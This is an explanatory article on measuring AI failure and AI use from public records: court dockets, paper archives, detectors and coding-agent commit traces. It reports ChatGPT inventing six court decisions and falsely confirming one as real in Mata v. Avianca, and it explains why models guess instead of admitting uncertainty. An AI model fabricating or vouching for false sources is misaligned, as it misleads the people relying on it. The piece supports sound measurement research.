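# Estimating AI failure rates from traces in public records

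## What counts as an AI failure in the public record, and what is a failure rate?

People use AI systems to draft court filings, scientific papers, patent applications and software, and some of the systems' mistakes stay in documents that anyone can inspect. Researchers have begun to collect these mistakes to estimate how often AI fails in ordinary use. As in epidemiology, they count the cases and divide by the number of cases there could have been. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a case and what to divide by.

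### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case is Roberto Mata's suit against the airline Avianca, which alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in 2019. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On March 1 Mata's side filed a ten-page response, Peter LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), which argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit and cited a series of court decisions in support.

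LoDuca had signed the document without reading any of those decisions. His colleague Steven Schwartz had written it, using cases he got from ChatGPT. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the firm's legal research service gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, and he thought ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue his point, then typed requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued.

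Avianca's lawyers first raised the problem on March 15, when they told the court that they could not find most of the cases and listed seven by name. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight, several of which were also ChatGPT text. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", was attributed to a federal appeals court, but that court's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number given for Varghese belonged to a different case, and the volume and page number to another. Schwartz had at some point asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real and was told yes. On May 25 Schwartz admitted where the cases came from, and on June 22 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By then they had acknowledged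 that ChatGPT had invented six decisions.

Nearly every step left a numbered entry on the court's docket: the filing, Avianca's reply, the judge's orders, the fake opinions and even Schwartz's prompts with ChatGPT's responses. Anyone can therefore repeat the check today. But the record is this detailed partly because of the lawyers' later conduct. Judge Castel remarks that if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders, "the record now would look quite different". If a lawyer quickly withdraws an identical error, it may leave only a line or two on a docket.

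The case illustrates most of the terms that the subject needs. LoDuca's filing is an *artifact*, meaning a document, citation, code change or other work product that ordinary use, rather than a test, has left in a record. The docket is a *public record*, a collection that an institution keeps and outsiders can inspect. ChatGPT runs on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text or code. The six invented decisions are *hallucinated citations*, which are LLM-generated references to papers or court cases that do not exist. "Hallucination" is the everyday word for a plausible falsehood from such a system, but NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses that term for erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, and notes in a footnote the complaint that "hallucination"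 attributes human characteristics to software.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses two stages of training to explain why models invent answers instead of admitting that they don't know. In the first stage, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so a model scores better by guessing. The volume and page number of a court decision seem similarly arbitrary, which would fit the citations in Mata, which were correct in form but wrong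 in substance.

The lawyers were still at fault. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service and searched for Varghese without finding it, though the order does not make clear whether that search came before the March filing. An AI failure in the public record therefore involves both an error by an AI system and a person who let it through, and a count of such failures measures the two together.

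### Why researchers turn to records

A researcher can also measure a failure rate in the laboratory by giving a model a set of prompts, reading every answer and counting the bad ones. The researcher then knows which model wrote each answer and how many answers there were, and public records seldom include either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the date. The paper treats these figures as a likely upper bound on the rate in real use, because nobody in the experiments had a chance to catch the errors before they were counted. The researcher also chooses the prompts, which may be very different from those a lawyer would write in a hurry.

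Records have the opposite strengths. They show what reached the public after people had chosen the tool, asked their own questions and done whatever checking they did. Zhao and colleagues used records when they audited the references in 2.5 million papers.

A list of failures built from user complaints will miss most of what an audit of the artifacts could find, because users mostly don't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 logged conversations between people and chatbots from about 2024 and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. When they substituted answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible in this sense.

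### Why citations are the favourite object

Researchers have studied citations more than anything else an LLM can get wrong, because citations are easy to check. A cited reference "exists or it does not", as Zhao and colleagues put it. Checking requires a database but no expertise in the subject, and two checkers should reach the same answer, as the opposing lawyers, the judge and a court clerk did in Mata.

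Most other claims are harder, as the rest of LoDuca's filing shows. It cites thirteen different decisions. ChatGPT invented six. A seventh, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision, but the volume and page number lead to an unrelated case. The other six exist, but Castel found that only one fully supported the point for which LoDuca cited it. Another supported its point in part, and four did not. So six, seven or eleven of the thirteen citations are faulty, depending on what counts as a fault. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten fabricated decisions in Mata, which matches the total if the six are added to four more non-existent cases cited inside the fake Varghese opinion.

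Raising the count from six to seven takes a closer look at a database, but raising it from seven to eleven takes someone who can read the decisions and understand the argument. Zhao and colleagues consider this last type of error, a real source cited for something it does not support, more common than the invented source, but they do not count it because reliable methods for detecting it are still under development. A statement in a doctor's note or a policy memo has no index to check it against. Even checking whether a source exists can give the wrong answer, because a search can fail when a work is obscure or its title contains a typing error. Researchers therefore use the term *unmatched reference* when a search of bibliographic databases finds nothing, whatever the reason.

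Researchers have applied the approach to four kinds of record. Scientific papers include reference lists, and the archives go back to before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare papers from before and after its release. Court filings are kept on dockets, and judges sometimes describe the errors in written decisions. Public software projects store each *commit*, a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a message, so researchers can trace a fault to the change that introduced it. Patent offices publish applications, including the technical descriptions and claims that applicants or their AI tools wrote.

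### Four quantities that share a name

A failure rate is the number of failures (the *numerator*) divided by the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred (the *denominator*). Mata contributes one filing to a numerator, but the docket does not show how many other lawyers used ChatGPT that spring and filed clean work, so it cannot supply the denominator. Collections of incidents have the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures of AI agents, warns that public disclosures lack "exposure denominators", and that the catalogue therefore cannot support attack-success rates or vendor rankings.

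Even with good denominators, "failure rate" can mean several different things. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 papers with 40 references each, or 400,000 references in all. For 1,000 of these papers, the authors asked an LLM for references, and it suggested ten per paper, two of them invented. In 950 of these papers, the authors checked the suggestions and deleted the invented ones. In the other 50, they checked nothing, so 100 invented references ended up in the archive. For simplicity, assume that nobody invents references without AI.

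| What people may call the "failure rate" | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per item in the record | 100 invented references | 400,000 references | 0.025% |
| Share of documents with at least one error | 50 affected papers | 10,000 papers | 0.5% |
| Errors per AI-assisted document | 100 invented references | 1,000 AI-assisted papers | 0.1 per paper |
| Errors per model output | 2,000 invented suggestions | 10,000 suggestions | 20% |

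All four results are correct, and the largest percentage is 800 times the smallest. The top two are *record rates*, the share of items in a public record that contain an AI error. One row counts references and the other counts papers. The bottom one is a *model error rate*, the share of a model's outputs that contain the error before anyone checks them. If all 1,000 authors had skipped the check, the archive would have contained 20 times as many invented references, with no change in the model.

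The third row is an average, not a share. It gives 0.1 errors per AI-assisted paper, but only 5% of those papers have a problem, because each affected paper has two errors. Real errors cluster as well. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI "scribes" (software that writes up medical consultations), reports 618 verified failures in 565 notes.

That averages more than one failure per note, but all the failures are in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total. One of the three products writes two notes per consultation, so a rate per consultation would differ from both figures.

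The model error rate depends just as much on the unit. Kalai and colleagues define it as the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error, and for hallucinations, any text with at least one plausible falsehood counts as an error. In the invented archive, the rate is 20% if each suggestion counts as an output, but 100% if each list of ten does, because every list contains two inventions.

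### Detectors and their mistakes

The third row of the table requires the number of papers that had help from AI, which real archives rarely supply. The share of all papers that had such help is the *prevalence* of AI assistance, here 10%. Researchers usually have to estimate prevalence with a detector, and two figures describe how good a detector is. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI-made items that it labels as AI-made. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of human-made items that it labels as AI-made.

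If AI-assisted papers count as AI-made, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 800 of the 1,000 AI-assisted papers and 450 of the 9,000 others. More than a third of its 1,250 flags would be wrong. If only 100 papers in the archive had used AI, the same detector would flag 80 of them and 495 human-made papers, and 86% of its flags would be wrong. The detector is equally accurate on each kind of paper in both cases, but a larger share of its flags is wrong in the second because human-made papers outnumber AI-assisted ones by much more.

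A researcher who knows both figures can correct the total, though not the individual labels:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 12.5% of the papers flagged, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%, the true value. The correction depends on accurate values for the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the real false-positive rate were 8% but the researcher assumed 5%, the detector would flag 15.2% of the papers and the formula would return 13.6%.

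The problem is worse when errors are rare. Suppose a database search misses 0.5% of the genuine references in the archive. About 2,000 real references would then go unmatched, along with the 100 that the model invented. A researcher who attributed all of them to AI would report about 21 times the true number.

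## How can researchers tell that a text was written with AI?

Researchers can sometimes tell from phrases that an author copied from a chatbot and failed to delete. In early 2023, readers found journal articles that still contained a chatbot's framing text, such as "As an AI language model", and others that included the words "regenerate response" from ChatGPT's interface. Outside papers about chatbots, such phrases almost always show that the author used one. They are also very rare. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, puts the number of cases at a few dozen, compared with several million papers published each year. Authors can remove these phrases by rereading their text carefully, so a search for them mostly finds papers that were not carefully reread.

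Many journals also ask authors to declare AI use, but few authors do. Gray found declarations in 1,551 of the roughly 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the journal index Web of Science, or 0.06%. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) searched the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers and found 392 declarations, after excluding mentions of the Gemini telescopes and of people named Claude. Even in 2025, only 0.81% of astronomy papers had one.

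A declaration of AI use is good evidence about the paper that contains it, but because authors choose what to admit, it is poor evidence about other papers. Gray cites a small sample in which about 80% of declarations were for proofreading and editing and only 3.5% were for generating text. In surveys, a larger share of users report generating text.

### Excess vocabulary

Most estimates rely on the fact that LLMs overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from studies of the Covid pandemic, which estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected based on earlier years. The paper applies the same comparison to word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

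For each word, they computed the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then projected the 2024 share from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT was already in use:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022)

If a word had become rarer from 2021 to 2022, the researchers set its projected rise to zero instead of projecting a further decline. This raises the expected share and so lowers the excess. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected, though still rare. "Potential" was already common, and its share exceeded the projection by 5.2 percentage points.

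Vocabulary changes for other reasons too, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. During the pandemic, there were large jumps in words that name a subject, such as "lockdown". In 2024, almost all the excess words were style words, which no new disease or research topic would explain. Two-thirds of these 379 style words were verbs.

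Any single word identifies few of the abstracts written with an LLM, so the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rare words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", it was 13.4 points higher. The researchers concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with an LLM.

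This is a lower bound because two kinds of AI-assisted abstract add nothing to the excess. Some contain none of the marker words, and others contain one that the author would have used anyway. Suppose a share *h* of human-written abstracts contain a marker, a share *m* of AI-assisted ones do, and a share *π* of all abstracts are AI-assisted. Then

observed share = (1 − π)h + πm, and so π = (observed share − h) ÷ (m − h)

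This is the formula for correcting a detector's total. The marker word serves as a crude detector with false-positive rate *h* and sensitivity *m*. Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting *m* to 1 gives the smallest *π* that fits the data, and the plain excess is smaller than that. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) illustrates this with the word "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 against a projected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but the formula with *m* = 1 gives 0.17 ÷ 0.67, so *π* is at least 25%.

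Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of words so common that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. This brings *m* close to 1, so the lower bound becomes an estimate. They estimate that 52% of full biomedical papers were AI-assisted in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. For 2024 abstracts they estimate 31%, more than twice the earlier bound.

The estimate depends heavily on the projection of human word use. In one of Holzwarth and colleagues' word sets, 83% of papers contained a marker in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. If human writing had not changed, the estimated share of AI-assisted papers would be 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. If the rate in human writing had risen to 88%, the estimate would be only 58%. The procedure recovered the true share to within two points in simulated papers, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, so it tested only the algebra,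 not the projection.

Gray used a simpler version on journal articles in all fields, taking the fastest yearly growth before 2023 as the normal rate. About 12% more of the 2024 articles than expected contained at least two of eight marker words. The surplus was only 0.6% for the control words "red", "blue" and "yellow", so a change in the database probably doesn't explain the increase.

### Mixture estimation

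Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, measured how AI text differs from human text across the whole vocabulary. They took their human sample from 2020 papers. To make the AI sample, they had an LLM reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from those outlines, so that the two samples had nearly the same content. For each word, they recorded the share of sentences in each sample that contained it.

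These shares give two probabilities for any new sentence *x*: *P(x)* if it comes from the human distribution and *Q(x)* if it comes from the AI one. Liang and colleagues treat a corpus as a mixture in which a fraction *α* of sentences is AI-modified:

D(x) = (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

They then look for the *α* that makes the observed sentences most probable by maximising the sum of log D(x) over all sentences. To get *P* and *Q*, they multiply the probabilities of the individual words as if words occurred independently. This assumption is false for real text, so the method needed testing on texts for which *α* was known.

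Researchers can estimate *α*, the share of sentences in a corpus that were written with AI, without labeling any document. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences, and 4% of sentences in a new corpus. Then *α* must be 25%, since 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The word is weak evidence about any one sentence, because 37.5% of the sentences containing it are human and 90% of AI sentences don't contain it. The estimate still works because the word's overall frequency is stable across thousands of sentences.

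To test their method, Liang and colleagues mixed AI text into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, at shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share, somewhat too high when there was little AI text and too low when there was a lot. They then estimated that in papers from September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature group's journals. For computer science abstracts from November 2022, the month that ended with ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 2.4%, which is best read as the method's false-positive rate.

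A Stanford team used the same approach outside science to estimate that AI wrote about 18% of complaints to a US consumer agency, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. James Zou, who led that work and the study of papers, says the tool could not establish whether an individual article used AI.

The method's weak point is its sample of AI text, which the researchers had to generate themselves. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two groups using different prompts and models estimated AI use in the same body of computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%. Saad and Ting avoid inventing prompts by studying the 392 astronomy papers whose authors declared AI use. Marker words appeared in those papers at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate, while neutral words such as "galaxy" appeared at almost the normal rate. However, authors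 who declare AI use may write differently from those who use it without declaring it.

Saad and Ting also show how much their estimate depends on the baseline. They extended the human word rates past 2020 in three ways, and the estimated share of astronomy papers written with LLMs in 2025 ranged from 54% to 80%. With further changes to the model, the lowest estimate was 36%. The statistical error on the 54% estimate was only eight percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how astronomers would have written without LLMs.

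### When marker words fade

In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of marker words that indicate AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" started to become less common in abstracts at that time. Other, less well-known marker words kept becoming more common. Saad and Ting estimate that the excess of marker words in astronomy more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

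Some marker words may have become less common because authors delete the ones they have read about, because newer models produce fewer of them, or both. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours the second explanation because only some of the marker words declined. But authors who delete only the famous words would produce the same pattern, and the timing of the decline, in spring 2024, fits that explanation better.

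When well-known AI words become less common, a lower bound on AI use still holds, but it becomes looser and can make AI use appear to fall while it is rising. Researchers can switch to less famous words, as Gray did, or let the strength of the signal change from year to year, as Saad and Ting did. It would be a bigger problem if people picked up AI vocabulary in their own writing, because the human baseline would rise and the method would count them as AI users. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use, which is plausible but is a judgement rather than a measurement.

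### Trained classifiers

To judge individual documents, researchers can use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. It scores each new passage and labels it AI-written if the score exceeds a threshold. The leading classifiers are commercial products, and outsiders can test them only by running them on texts of known origin.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four LLMs wrote a counterpart to each passage. None of the passages was scientific. Epoch AI, a research organisation, included scientific papers in its 2026 test, which used 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Three newer models wrote a piece imitating each writer, based on five of that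 writer's passages, and then a second piece on the same topic from a short prompt.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jabarian and Imas**, threshold 0.5 | | | |
| Human passages flagged | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| AI passages missed, by model | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| **Epoch AI**, default settings | | | |
| Human blogs flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Human fiction flagged | 0% | 0% | 10% |
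| Human scientific text flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AI text from a short prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI blogs in an author's style, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| AI fiction in an author's style, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI scientific text in an author's style, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These are good results for human text. In Jabarian and Imas's comparison, an open-source classifier trained on the output of the much older GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages. Still, although Epoch AI found no false positives among 495 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and perhaps higher because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. Short texts are harder to classify. On product reviews of about 80 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false-positive rates of 0.5% for Pangram, 1.7% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero, even with thresholds tuned to that genre.

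Detectors' misses matter more for science. Each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific passages that models wrote with an author's earlier prose to imitate. Pangram missed 48% of those written by Google's Gemini.

Detectors disagree more on real documents than on test passages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 articles, and it labelled 108 of these human when Pangram had labelled them AI. Researchers have also run a detector on 1,600 court complaints. Detecting AI-written computer code requires different methods.

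### Correcting the flagged share

The formula that turned counts of marker words into a share of AI-assisted abstracts also corrects a classifier's total. For a detector with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, it reads

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

The table applies this to 10,000 texts and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | True share 2% | True share 20% |
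|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted texts flagged | 180 of 200 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Human texts flagged | 98 of 9,800 | 80 of 8,000 |
| Flagged share | 2.78% | 18.80% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 4% |
| Estimate if the researcher uses *f* = 1% (correct) | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Estimate if the researcher assumes *f* = 0% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Estimate if the researcher assumes *f* = 2% | 0.9% | 19.1% |

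When AI use is rare, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate can halve the estimate or raise it by half, but it has little effect when 20% of texts are AI-assisted. An error in the assumed sensitivity shifts the estimate by about the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the detector catches 75% of AI-assisted texts and the researcher assumes 90%, the estimate will be about 17% too low.

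Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate by running it on archived texts from before ChatGPT, because any flag on those is almost certainly false. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with old essays and found very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram. Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written text, and counting that label as AI use raised the rates considerably. The rates per applicant were higher still, because each applicant submits several essays and any of them could be falsely flagged.

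The old texts have to be the same kind as the new ones. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple classifier on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. Its false-positive rate was 1% on similar texts, but it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 as AI-written.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate, since no archive has a labelled set of AI-assisted texts. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles, or 2.7%. It flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed using AI in the writing. The sample is small, but a sensitivity near 40% in real use would be far below the laboratory figures, and 2.7% would seriously underestimate the share of articles written with AI.

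### Editing, evasion and second-language writers

Detectors miss some AI-assisted text partly because much of it mixes human and AI writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an LLM rework published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. When the LLM wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. When it only polished the existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A detector's sensitivity thus depends on how authors use AI, and a flag does not show whether the AI drafted the text or only polished it.

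Their figures allow a rough correction for real abstracts. Of those published from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. If all AI use were polishing, dividing these rates by each detector's sensitivity to polished text would give 23% and 24%. If it were all drafting, dividing by their sensitivity to drafted text would give 15% and 11%. The closer match under polishing hints that most of the AI use was polishing, but with only 336 abstracts it may be chance.

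Word-based methods also have to set how much AI editing counts as AI writing. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point, so their 22.5% estimate leaves out most light correction. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if AI has left marker words anywhere in it.

Authors can also hide AI use on purpose with "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. When Jabarian and Imas tested another humanizer, StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. No detector has therefore been shown to be robust to humanizers in general. This is a serious problem for a teacher judging one essay but a milder one for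 a researcher estimating the share of texts written with AI, because humanizers lower the detector's sensitivity and so push the estimate down. The size of that error depends on how many authors use humanizers, which is unknown for scientific papers.

AI detectors have been accused of bias against non-native writers since 2023, when a Stanford group tested seven of them on 91 English essays by Chinese students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. The proposed explanation was that many detectors of the time treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model, and writers with a small vocabulary produce predictable text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of this explanation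 in which ChatGPT enriched the word choice of the Chinese students' essays. The detectors then flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now helped write them.

Whether the bias persists seems to depend on the language and the detector. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in three types of detector for Czech, where learners' grammatical errors make their text less predictable than that of native speakers. But when they measured the English essays with a newer language model, those by Chinese students were still more predictable than the American ones, so English detectors that rely on perplexity may still be biased. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native authors before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for the crudest method, with Fast-DetectGPT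 at 25%. The study had no manuscripts by native authors for comparison, so it cannot establish bias, but several of the tools had false-positive rates too high for this purpose. The company Pangram reports a rate of 0.032% for its own detector on non-native English.

Researchers estimating a total can again address this problem by measuring false positives on old texts by the same kinds of author. Liang and colleagues note that their estimates for 2022 were low even though the papers included many by multilingual scholars. This is reassuring only while the mix of authors stays roughly the same.

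### How much scientific writing involves AI?

The estimates differ widely, largely because they count different things.

| Texts | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 (Kobak and colleagues) | Excess vocabulary | At least 13.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Excess vocabulary, *m* close to 1 | 31% |
| Journal articles in all fields, 2024 (Gray) | Excess vocabulary, two markers | About 12% |
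| Sentences in computer science abstracts, September 2024 (Liang and colleagues) | Mixture | 22.5% |
| Full astronomy papers, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | Mixture, set by declared papers | 54–80% |
| Full biomedical papers, December 2025 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Excess vocabulary, *m* close to 1 | 89% |

Authors have many more chances to use AI in a full paper than in an abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues checked this by taking random 255-word excerpts from December 2025 papers. They found signs of AI in 68% of excerpts from discussion sections and 32% of excerpts from methods sections, compared with 89% of whole papers.

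Classifiers give lower figures. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a new detector, flagged 4.1% of the text sections in preprints from 2023 and 25.4% in those from January to July 2026. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, put the share near zero in fiscal 2022 and at 19.2% in fiscal 2026. These figures are not adjusted for the AI text that classifiers miss, which often includes text that AI only lightly edited.

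Survey evidence supports the higher estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for writing assistance. Some AI assistance was probably the norm in biomedical papers by late 2025, but the exact share is much less certain than a figure such as 89% suggests.

### From AI assistance to AI error

None of these methods can show that AI caused a particular mistake. Gray stresses that marker words do not show how AI was used in any specific paper, and that most of the use may be harmless polishing or translation. He also reports that papers with marker words are retracted perhaps almost twice as often as others. This does not establish that AI made those papers worse, because authors who work carelessly or under pressure may be more likely both to use AI and to make mistakes of their own.

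As more papers are written with AI, traces of AI use in a paper become weaker evidence that AI caused its errors. Suppose 89% of papers have AI-assisted prose, and a certain kind of error is unrelated to AI and equally common in all papers. Then 89% of the papers with that error will also have AI-assisted prose, and a researcher who blamed AI for those errors would be wrong every time.

A detector can also miss AI use when a person writes the text but takes its content from AI. In Mata v. Avianca, Steven Schwartz wrote the filing himself but took the cases from ChatGPT, which had invented six of the decisions he cited. Even a perfect detector could have classified his prose as human.

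## How can researchers tell which code an AI wrote?

Software often includes a record of the tools its author used, but scientific papers seldom do. Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository*, which stores the current version and every earlier one. Each saved set of changes, called a *commit*, includes a message, the time, and the author's name and email address. On GitHub, the most common site for hosting repositories, programmers can propose merging changes into a project by opening a *pull request*, which other people usually review before accepting. GitHub keeps the pull request's title and description, the account that opened it, the reviewers' comments, and the name of the branch (the separate line of work that contains the changes).

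An AI tool can leave its name in any of these places, but not every tool does. The first coding assistants, such as the original GitHub Copilot of 2021, completed lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer saved the result under their own name. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used such an assistant. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, carry out whole tasks. They read a project's files, edit them, run tests and often save the commits, and many leave their names. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. The line starts with "Co-authored-by:", the label GitHub recommends for commits with several authors (*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, 2026).

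### Four types of trace

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) sort these traces into four types. They searched the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other sites.

| Type of trace | Example | Found in the December 2024 archive | Correct in hand checks (October 2025, April 2026) |
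|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account: the tool commits under its own name and email address | OpenHands | 7,972 commits | 100%, 100% |
| Message signature: the commit message contains a standard phrase | Replit | 385,668 commits | 75.0%, 90.5% |
| Name tag: the human author's name ends in a suffix such as "(aider)" | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 78.9%, 86.8% |
| Configuration file only: the project contains instructions for the tool, but its commits rarely mention it | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects | not checked, 92.0% |

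A search for one type of trace can miss a tool almost completely. Only four projects in the archive had a configuration file for Aider, although hundreds of developers were using it. A configuration file also shows only that someone set up a tool in a project, not which commits the tool helped with.

Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of each search's results by hand, judging whether each item was a real trace of the tool. They report 495 labels, though the samples they list add up to 485. The search for bot accounts was the most accurate because it looks for a specific email address. Looser searches also match people. For example, some programmers are named Claude, and of eight commits by authors displayed as "Claude", none came from the tool in one version of the archive and four did in the other. A signature also doesn't show how much the tool wrote. In seven of the 146 correctly identified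 commits with a signature, a person had written the commit and credited an agent as co-author.

Combining traces matters most for Claude Code. In the October 2025 archive, its bot account had made 28,154 commits. Also counting commits identified by message signatures raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many, and moved Claude Code from fifth to second place among the agents.

Khosravani and Mockus call the combined figure a lower bound, which is reasonable but not certain, because only 75% of the message signatures in that archive were correct. That percentage covers several tools together, and Claude Code's signatures may be more reliable. If 75% did apply to Claude Code, about 645,000 of the commits would be genuine, still 23 times the bot-account figure.

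The search probably missed more commits than it falsely matched. Programmers can switch off Claude Code's signature, make the commits themselves, or tell the agent not to sign them, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid signing. In the April 2026 archive, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, but 36.4% of them had no commit with Claude's account or signature. Some of these projects used Claude Code without leaving either mark in their commits, though others may never have used it.

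The gap persists in newer projects, where AI use is much more visible. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents in 72% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Yet among the new projects with signs of an agent in their files, 27% had no commit they could attribute to AI.

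### Pull requests and commits show different tools

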